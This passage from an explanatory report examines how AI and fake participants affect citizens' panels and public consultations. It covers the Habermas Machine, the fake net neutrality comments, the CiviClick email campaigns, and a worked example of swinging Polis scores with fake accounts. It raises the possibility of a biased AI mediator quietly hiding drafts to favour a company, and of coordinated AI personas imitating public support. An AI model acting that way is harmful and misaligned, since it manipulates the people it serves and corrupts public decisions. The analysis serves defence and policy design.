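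The evidence on knowledge is much broader. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters. Each voter judged whether factual claims about a measure were true or false. Voters who did not read the panel's statement answered 44 percent correctly, and reading it raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. In a comparison with the state's own guide, voters who read the statement answered 50 percent correctly, against 44 percent for those who read the guide.

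Democrats and Republicans learned about equally. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) reanalyzed the same experiments in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* and found slightly smaller gains among racial and ethnic minorities and in some income groups.

The review of Measure 73 was the only one that produced no overall gain in knowledge, although the 2018 paper reports that its statement did affect what voters knew. If the combined analysis is right, the statement changed many votes without making voters better informed about the claims tested. Some readers may have simply trusted the panel, which voted 21 to 3. That can be a sensible shortcut, but it depends on the panel being reliable.

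### How many votes could a panel protect?

A statement helps only the voters who read it. Gastil's surveys found that over 40 percent of Oregon voters became familiar with the review in 2010, and most of them said they had read the statement. *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections* (Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, 2014) reports that most voters had heard of the review in 2012, and that about two-thirds of readers found the statements helpful.

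Suppose a campaign has won 20,000 votes with a false claim in a region with a million voters, and 30 percent of voters read the panel's statement. The statement would reach 6,000 of the misled voters. If one in ten of them learned that the claim was false and switched back, the campaign would lose 600 votes, or 3 percent of its gain.

The panel's overall verdict could matter far more. If reading it doubled opposition from 20 to 40 percent among the region's 300,000 readers, it would move 60,000 votes. That estimate is probably too high for a typical measure, since it assumes that the effect would be like the one in the Measure 73 experiment and that none of it would fade before the vote. But it shows why someone might lobby the panel, which has even fewer members to win over than a citizens' assembly.

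In principle, the review filters out manipulation better than most designs, because several days of questions and replies can expose a misleading argument, and a good argument reaches every voter at no cost to the campaign. The experiments show that readers became more accurate, but did not test whether those readers were better at resisting a misleading advertisement later.

### Would voters trust a panel under attack?

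The Living Library's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, a summary of research on the Oregon model, reports that people were on average unsure about these panels or leaned towards distrust. Telling them how a panel worked did not increase their trust. One result suggested that they trusted it less after learning that it had heard from both sides.

Surprisingly, trust in the panels may not matter much. The same research found that the statements affected votes and knowledge largely regardless of it. Gastil and colleagues found that people with more faith in public deliberation learned modestly more from the statements.

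A campaign that made voters more suspicious of panels in general might therefore do limited damage. A specific accusation, such as a faked recording of a panelist taking a bribe, could do more damage, but these studies did not test one. Such an accusation might also stop people from reading the statement. If half as many people read it, it could protect only half as many votes.

Oregon's review has suffered more from a lack of money than from attacks on its reputation. It relies on donations and cannot accept them from companies, unions or political committees. This protects its independence, but the Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020) says there was no statewide review in 2018 or 2020 because the money had run out. A 2023 bill in the Oregon Legislature proposed abolishing the commission that runs the reviews. In 2026 there was nothing to review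 because, for the first time since 1966, no citizens' initiative qualified for the November ballot (News From The States, 2026).

A public budget would make the review more dependable, although it would also give politicians a way to punish a panel they disliked.

### An AI that writes the group's statement

So far, people have done the moderating and writing. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI that drafts statements on a group's behalf. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion among equals. It works in several steps:

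1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines those rankings to choose which drafts the members see.
4. Members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The AI writes revised versions, and members choose between them.

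The experiments, which included a virtual citizens' assembly, involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The revised statements incorporated minority criticisms while still reflecting the majority's view.

A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, though the AI can serve many groups at once. The system also did not check facts, so if all the members of a group believed the same false claim, it could include that claim in a statement they liked. The experiments measured how much members agreed after the process, not whether they would resist persuasion later.

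A biased AI mediator could influence a group's statement without writing anything the group disliked. Suppose two drafts would get average ratings of 5.4 and 5.2 out of 7, and the second is slightly more favorable to a certain company. If the AI showed only the second, members would probably be satisfied and would never see the first. If the same AI mediated all 20 small groups in an assembly, its bias could affect all 20 statements, whereas 20 human moderators would be less likely to share the same bias.

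An experiment on a simpler tool shows that this kind of influence is possible. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, using an AI that suggested text favoring one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. Habermas Machine users write their opinions without AI help, which protects the first step, but the AI still writes the statement they respond to.

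A vote between several drafts gives little protection if the same biased model wrote all of them. Organizers could reduce the risk by publishing every draft and the predicted rankings. They could also let members write their own drafts, or have a second company's model work from the same opinions and look for consistent differences.

AI can also help with discussions without writing their conclusions. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), Argyle and colleagues had an AI suggest more respectful wording for messages in online conversations about gun control. The conversations improved, but people's views on gun policy did not measurably change, which is reassuring for a tool meant to improve discussion without steering it. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues examine whether automated moderation could spread the benefits of deliberation to many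 more voters. Software that mainly keeps the discussion moving has less power over the result than software that writes the group's statement, although it could still favor one side by choosing who speaks or for how long.

### Does meeting in person remove AI's advantage?

Structured deliberation probably removes much of AI's persuasive advantage. This is an inference from Hackenburg and colleagues' study of one-to-one text chats, where AI lost its lead over coached debaters once it had to match their speed and message length.

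Meeting in person imposes similar limits. If 13 people share a 90-minute session equally, each can speak for about seven minutes, or roughly 1,000 words. The AI wrote about that much in three or four replies when nothing slowed it down. A participant could still bring arguments prepared by AI, but would have to deliver them at human speed and answer questions about them.

A group also has more chances to catch a false claim than a single listener in a private chat. If each person has a 10 percent chance of recognizing that the claim is false, the chance that at least one of 12 listeners does is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 percent. The calculation assumes that people's knowledge is independent, which is more realistic in a mixed group than in one whose members all follow the same news. It also assumes that whoever notices the error is willing to say so, and a good moderator can make that easier.

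## Can open consultations survive synthetic participants?

Open consultations can survive synthetic participants if officials use them to collect arguments, but probably not if officials treat comment counts as a measure of public opinion, because software can generate almost any number of comments. An attacker can imitate supporters in a consultation, whereas in an election or a citizens' assembly they have to change somebody's mind.

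The imitation may then persuade real people. Officials may overestimate how much voters care about an issue, and citizens may adopt a view because it looks popular. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news website one false upvote each. Those comments' final ratings were 25 percent higher on average. The result suggests that a little false support can attract real support, though people care much less about a comment's rating than about a public policy.

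### Twenty-two million comments

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million were fake, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021).

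Fake comments came from both sides. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favor of net neutrality, using invented names. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million on the same side. The other 8.5 million supported repeal and came from a campaign on which an industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million, or about 49 cents a comment. According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover."

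The industry's campaign relied on lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details, which were supposed to find people who agreed to send a comment. One subcontractor claimed that its advertisements had recruited more than 1.5 million people, but BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* reports that none of them had agreed to anything. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database posted online and taken most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC consultation.

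The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, although the campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs. Three other lead generators, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay $4.4 million.

The FCC voted three to two that December to repeal the rules. The fake comments probably did not decide the vote, since Pai had proposed the repeal before the consultation opened and more of the fakes opposed it than supported it. The genuine comments do not seem to have mattered much either. Ryan Singel, then at Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments that were not duplicates or form letters and found that 99.7 percent opposed repeal.

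### Arguments or numbers?

American agencies must respond to significant arguments in public comments, and a court can send a rule back if they don't. But the Administrative Procedure Act does not require them to consider how many comments they receive, as two former federal officials who used to read and answer comments point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026). When the FCC repealed net neutrality, a few comments from local governments had more effect in court than 18 million fake ones. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but told the FCC to reconsider three issues, including public safety, which those governments had raised.

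Judging comments by their arguments is a good way to filter them. Repeating an argument a million times gives it no extra weight, and one honest person can still change a rule by submitting a new and relevant fact.

In practice, comment totals still get attention. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a flaw in the website that collects most federal comments. Anyone who attached a file could state how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the site added that number to the public total. In a test, they raised the count for one land-management proposal from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true number was about 164,000. The flaw let people fake mass support without AI or fake names until September 2026, when the General Services Administration,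 which runs the site, stopped asking how many people a file represented.

Agencies' own use of AI could make the number of comments on each side matter more. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposal, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). This saves time, but synthetic participants can change a tally of sentiment more easily than any other part of a consultation.

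AI-written comments can also cause trouble for officials who read everything carefully. If 20,000 of them each made a slightly different point and took five minutes to assess, staff would need nearly 1,700 hours to get through them.

### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California, voted seven to five to reject rules to phase down gas heaters. The district's staff had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items attract fewer than ten. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots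 advocacy platform."

One of the emails thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written. Agency staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three denied any knowledge of it, according to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of supposed senders who would deny knowledge of their emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

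Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails, despite the investigation's headline. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign and had earlier said the company contacted over half a million people to get the messages. If all 20,000 messages were genuine, about 4 percent of those people responded, which is high for mass outreach but not impossible.

Their effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said its platform "made the ultimate difference," but he has an interest in saying so. Nearly 40 local governments had also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Still, the emails could have decided the vote, since two board members changing sides would have changed the result.

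Similar complaints have come from elsewhere:

- In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending emails that opposed air-quality rules. The emails came through Speak4, another platform with AI features, and Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) names the client as a coalition organized by the Bay Area Council. The Sierra Club supports the rules.
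- In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick had handled that campaign too.
- In Washington, nearly 12,000 comments supported a 2026 proposal to ease private investments into 401(k) retirement plans. Bloomberg found that they used five templates and that some carried the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026).

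Nobody has shown that AI wrote the comments in these cases either, and the five templates suggest a much simpler method. The larger group of comments, more than 30,000, opposed the 401(k) proposal, but a final version still reached the White House for review in November 2026.

The documented cases may be misleading, because investigators mostly find the careless ones. Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, made this point about the fake net neutrality comments, which were detectable because they were crude. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 comments written by an early language model to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid program. They made up more than half of the total, and people who tried to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then withdrew them. In a later experiment, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner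 (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators. The response rate for emails written by AI was less than two percentage points lower than for those written by humans.

### A crowd with one owner

The comments in these campaigns were single messages. The coordinated AI personas that Schroeder and colleagues warn about could spend months in online communities, adapting to what people there respond to. Investigators usually find coordinated accounts by looking for activity too similar to be a coincidence. Personas with their own schedules, slang and opinions on other subjects would be much harder to detect this way.

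Synthetic participants would harm open consultations by making the responses less independent. A thousand matching responses are some evidence for a view if a thousand people reached it separately, but they express only one opinion if they come from personas run by one operator.

The evidence supports parts of this warning better than the whole. In experiments, language models can already keep up a persona and coordinate with each other. Schroeder and colleagues also cite a study by Damon Centola and colleagues (2018), which found that a committed minority of about 25 percent could overturn an established convention in small online groups. But the convention was only what to call a person in a photograph, and people have stronger reasons for their political views.

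The main historical case, Russia's 2016 influence campaign on Twitter, is not very alarming. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of human-run operations, which AI could remove. The result is equally consistent with the view that scarce attention limits such campaigns. A consultation is a better target than Twitter in this respect, because officials are obliged to give submissions their attention.

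### How Polis looks for agreement

Polis, an open-source consultation tool, gives people less reason to flood a discussion with repeated comments. It works as follows:

1. Organizers ask a question and provide some short statements about it.
2. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each statement. They can add statements, but they can't reply to anyone.
3. The software records each person's votes as a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
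4. It finds the patterns that account for most of the differences between rows, and uses them to place people on a map. People who vote alike appear close together.
5. It divides the map into a few groups.
6. It shows which statements distinguish each group, and which ones all the groups support.

To rank statements by agreement across groups, Polis multiplies the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for statements with few votes. If 80 percent of one group and 70 percent of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If everyone in the first group agrees but only 10 percent of the second does, it scores 0.1.

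Taiwan made the method well known through vTaiwan, a consultation process that civic technologists and the government started in 2014. In 2015 they used Polis to discuss Uber. Participants split over whether to allow the service, but about 95 percent agreed that the government should use the occasion to make taxis improve their quality. The government later let ride-hailing apps operate with licensed drivers. By 2018 vTaiwan had considered 26 issues, and about 80 percent had led to some government action, although officials were free to ignore the results.

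Polis can also find the disagreements most worth discussing. In a consultation on AI governance described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), vTaiwan participants began their deliberation with the five statements that had most divided people online. Their views moved closer together, more on some statements than on others.

### A false group or a false agreement

Suppose 1,000 people use Polis to discuss housing, and the software sorts them into group A, with 600 people, and group B, with 400. Landlords want a tax exemption that group A likes and group B doesn't. A compromise without the exemption has fairly broad support.

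| Statement and attack | A agrees | B agrees | Fake group agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption, no fakes | 90% | 20% | | 0.18 |
| Exemption, 10,000 fakes voting like A | 99% | 20% | | 0.20 |
| Exemption, 400 fakes posing as B | 90% | 60% | | 0.54 |
| Compromise, no fakes | 75% | 70% | | 0.53 |
| Compromise, 100 fakes in their own group | 75% | 70% | 5% | 0.03 |

Adding 10,000 fake supporters to group A barely helps the landlords, because they already have that group's support. To create a false agreement, they need accounts that vote like group B on everything except the exemption. Just 400 of these would put the exemption ahead of the compromise. At the prices the Cambridge researchers reported for phone checks, the accounts would cost about $40 in Britain and $2,000 in Japan.

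Creating a false group takes even less effort. If 100 fake accounts vote alike, and differently from everyone else, Polis may treat them as a third group whose agreement a statement also needs. They could then come close to vetoing the compromise, whereas in an ordinary vote they would only reduce its support from 73 to 67 percent.

Real attacks would be less predictable, since the groups change as people join, and 100 accounts might not be enough to form a group. But research on a related system suggests that such attacks could work. X's Community Notes shows a correction to a post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Truong and colleagues (2025) simulated attacks on it and found that between 5 and 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes.

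### What identity checks stop

Checking that commenters' names belong to real people would have done little to stop the industry's net neutrality campaign, because it used real names. Consultation organizers need to know that the named person sent the comment. Asking people afterwards whether they sent it works badly, as the five replies in Southern California showed.

**Verified identity**, such as a login tied to a government document, would stop most comments filed under invented names or the names of dead or impersonated people. It would also shut out people without documents and deter some others from commenting. In 2026, for example, the Census Bureau proposed leaving undocumented immigrants out of the population counts that decide how many seats each state gets in Congress. Many of them would not want to identify themselves to the government in order to object. Schroeder and colleagues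 raise the same concern about dissidents and whistleblowers, and note that attackers can hijack verified accounts.

Lighter checks on participants intrude less on privacy but also stop fewer fake comments. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports suggestions that agencies ask people for their ZIP code or their stake in the issue. These questions would deter a casual prankster, but a campaign that buys names from a lead generator can buy the ZIP codes too.

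**Proof that an account belongs to one person** doesn't have to reveal who that person is. The company World, for example, scans people's irises and issues a credential that lets them prove they are human and haven't already taken part. This would stop one operator from running 400 accounts in the housing example. But participants would have to live near a scanner and trust somebody with a biometric scan, and they could still rent their credentials to a campaign.

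Schroeder and colleagues suggest re-verifying people periodically and charging a symbolic fee. A fee of $1 per comment would have tripled the cost of the broadband industry's fakes, from $4.2 million to $12.7 million. But it would have added only about $20,000 to the cost of the campaign in Southern California, probably a small sum for the companies involved, and it would have discouraged some honest residents.

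**Invitation by lottery** prevents an attacker from adding participants at will. In March 2024, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask about fraudulent online advertisements. It selected about 450 of the volunteers to reflect the population and had them deliberate online in small groups. Within months, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers. The method requires a list of phone numbers or addresses, and someone with many SIM cards has more chances of being invited. It also leaves out nearly everybody, including people who know about problems officials have overlooked.

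An agency could avoid this last drawback by collecting arguments separately from measuring support. Anyone could still submit arguments, and officials who wanted to know how many people agreed would survey a random sample. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Fake comments can't change its results, though the public would still be open to ordinary persuasion.

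**Weighting by agreement across groups** requires no personal information and excludes nobody, but it is vulnerable to the two attacks in the housing example. It would be much harder to manipulate if combined with proof that each account is one person. It would also disadvantage some honest participants, because a minority asking for something that most people dislike would score badly, however good its case.

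### Real people with AI-written comments

None of these defences stops a real person from submitting text that AI wrote, and it isn't clear that they should. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) acknowledges that AI has made it easier for people to take part by helping them draft comments. Someone who writes English badly or works two jobs may have a good argument and no other way to present it. In Britain, one company sells a service that helps residents object to housing projects, which is useful to people with a real grievance but could also overwhelm planning officers with objections.

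California has tried to define who counts as a participant. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159, which the governor approved in September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) explains that, as introduced, the bill excluded AI systems from terms such as "person" and "member of the public" in the state's laws on meetings, records and rulemaking. Such a definition lets an agency disregard a bot acting alone but doesn't help the agency recognize one. It also doesn't exclude a resident who signs an AI's draft, since the resident is still a member of the public.

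Cabaldon told Planning Magazine that public comment used to take some effort, which showed officials how much people cared. AI removes that signal even when every commenter is real and sincere. A campaign may not need fake people, since AI can get real ones to act, as it did in the British petition experiments. If a chatbot persuades 20,000 residents to send comments it wrote for them, the comments will pass every identity check, and officials will have to judge whether the arguments are good.
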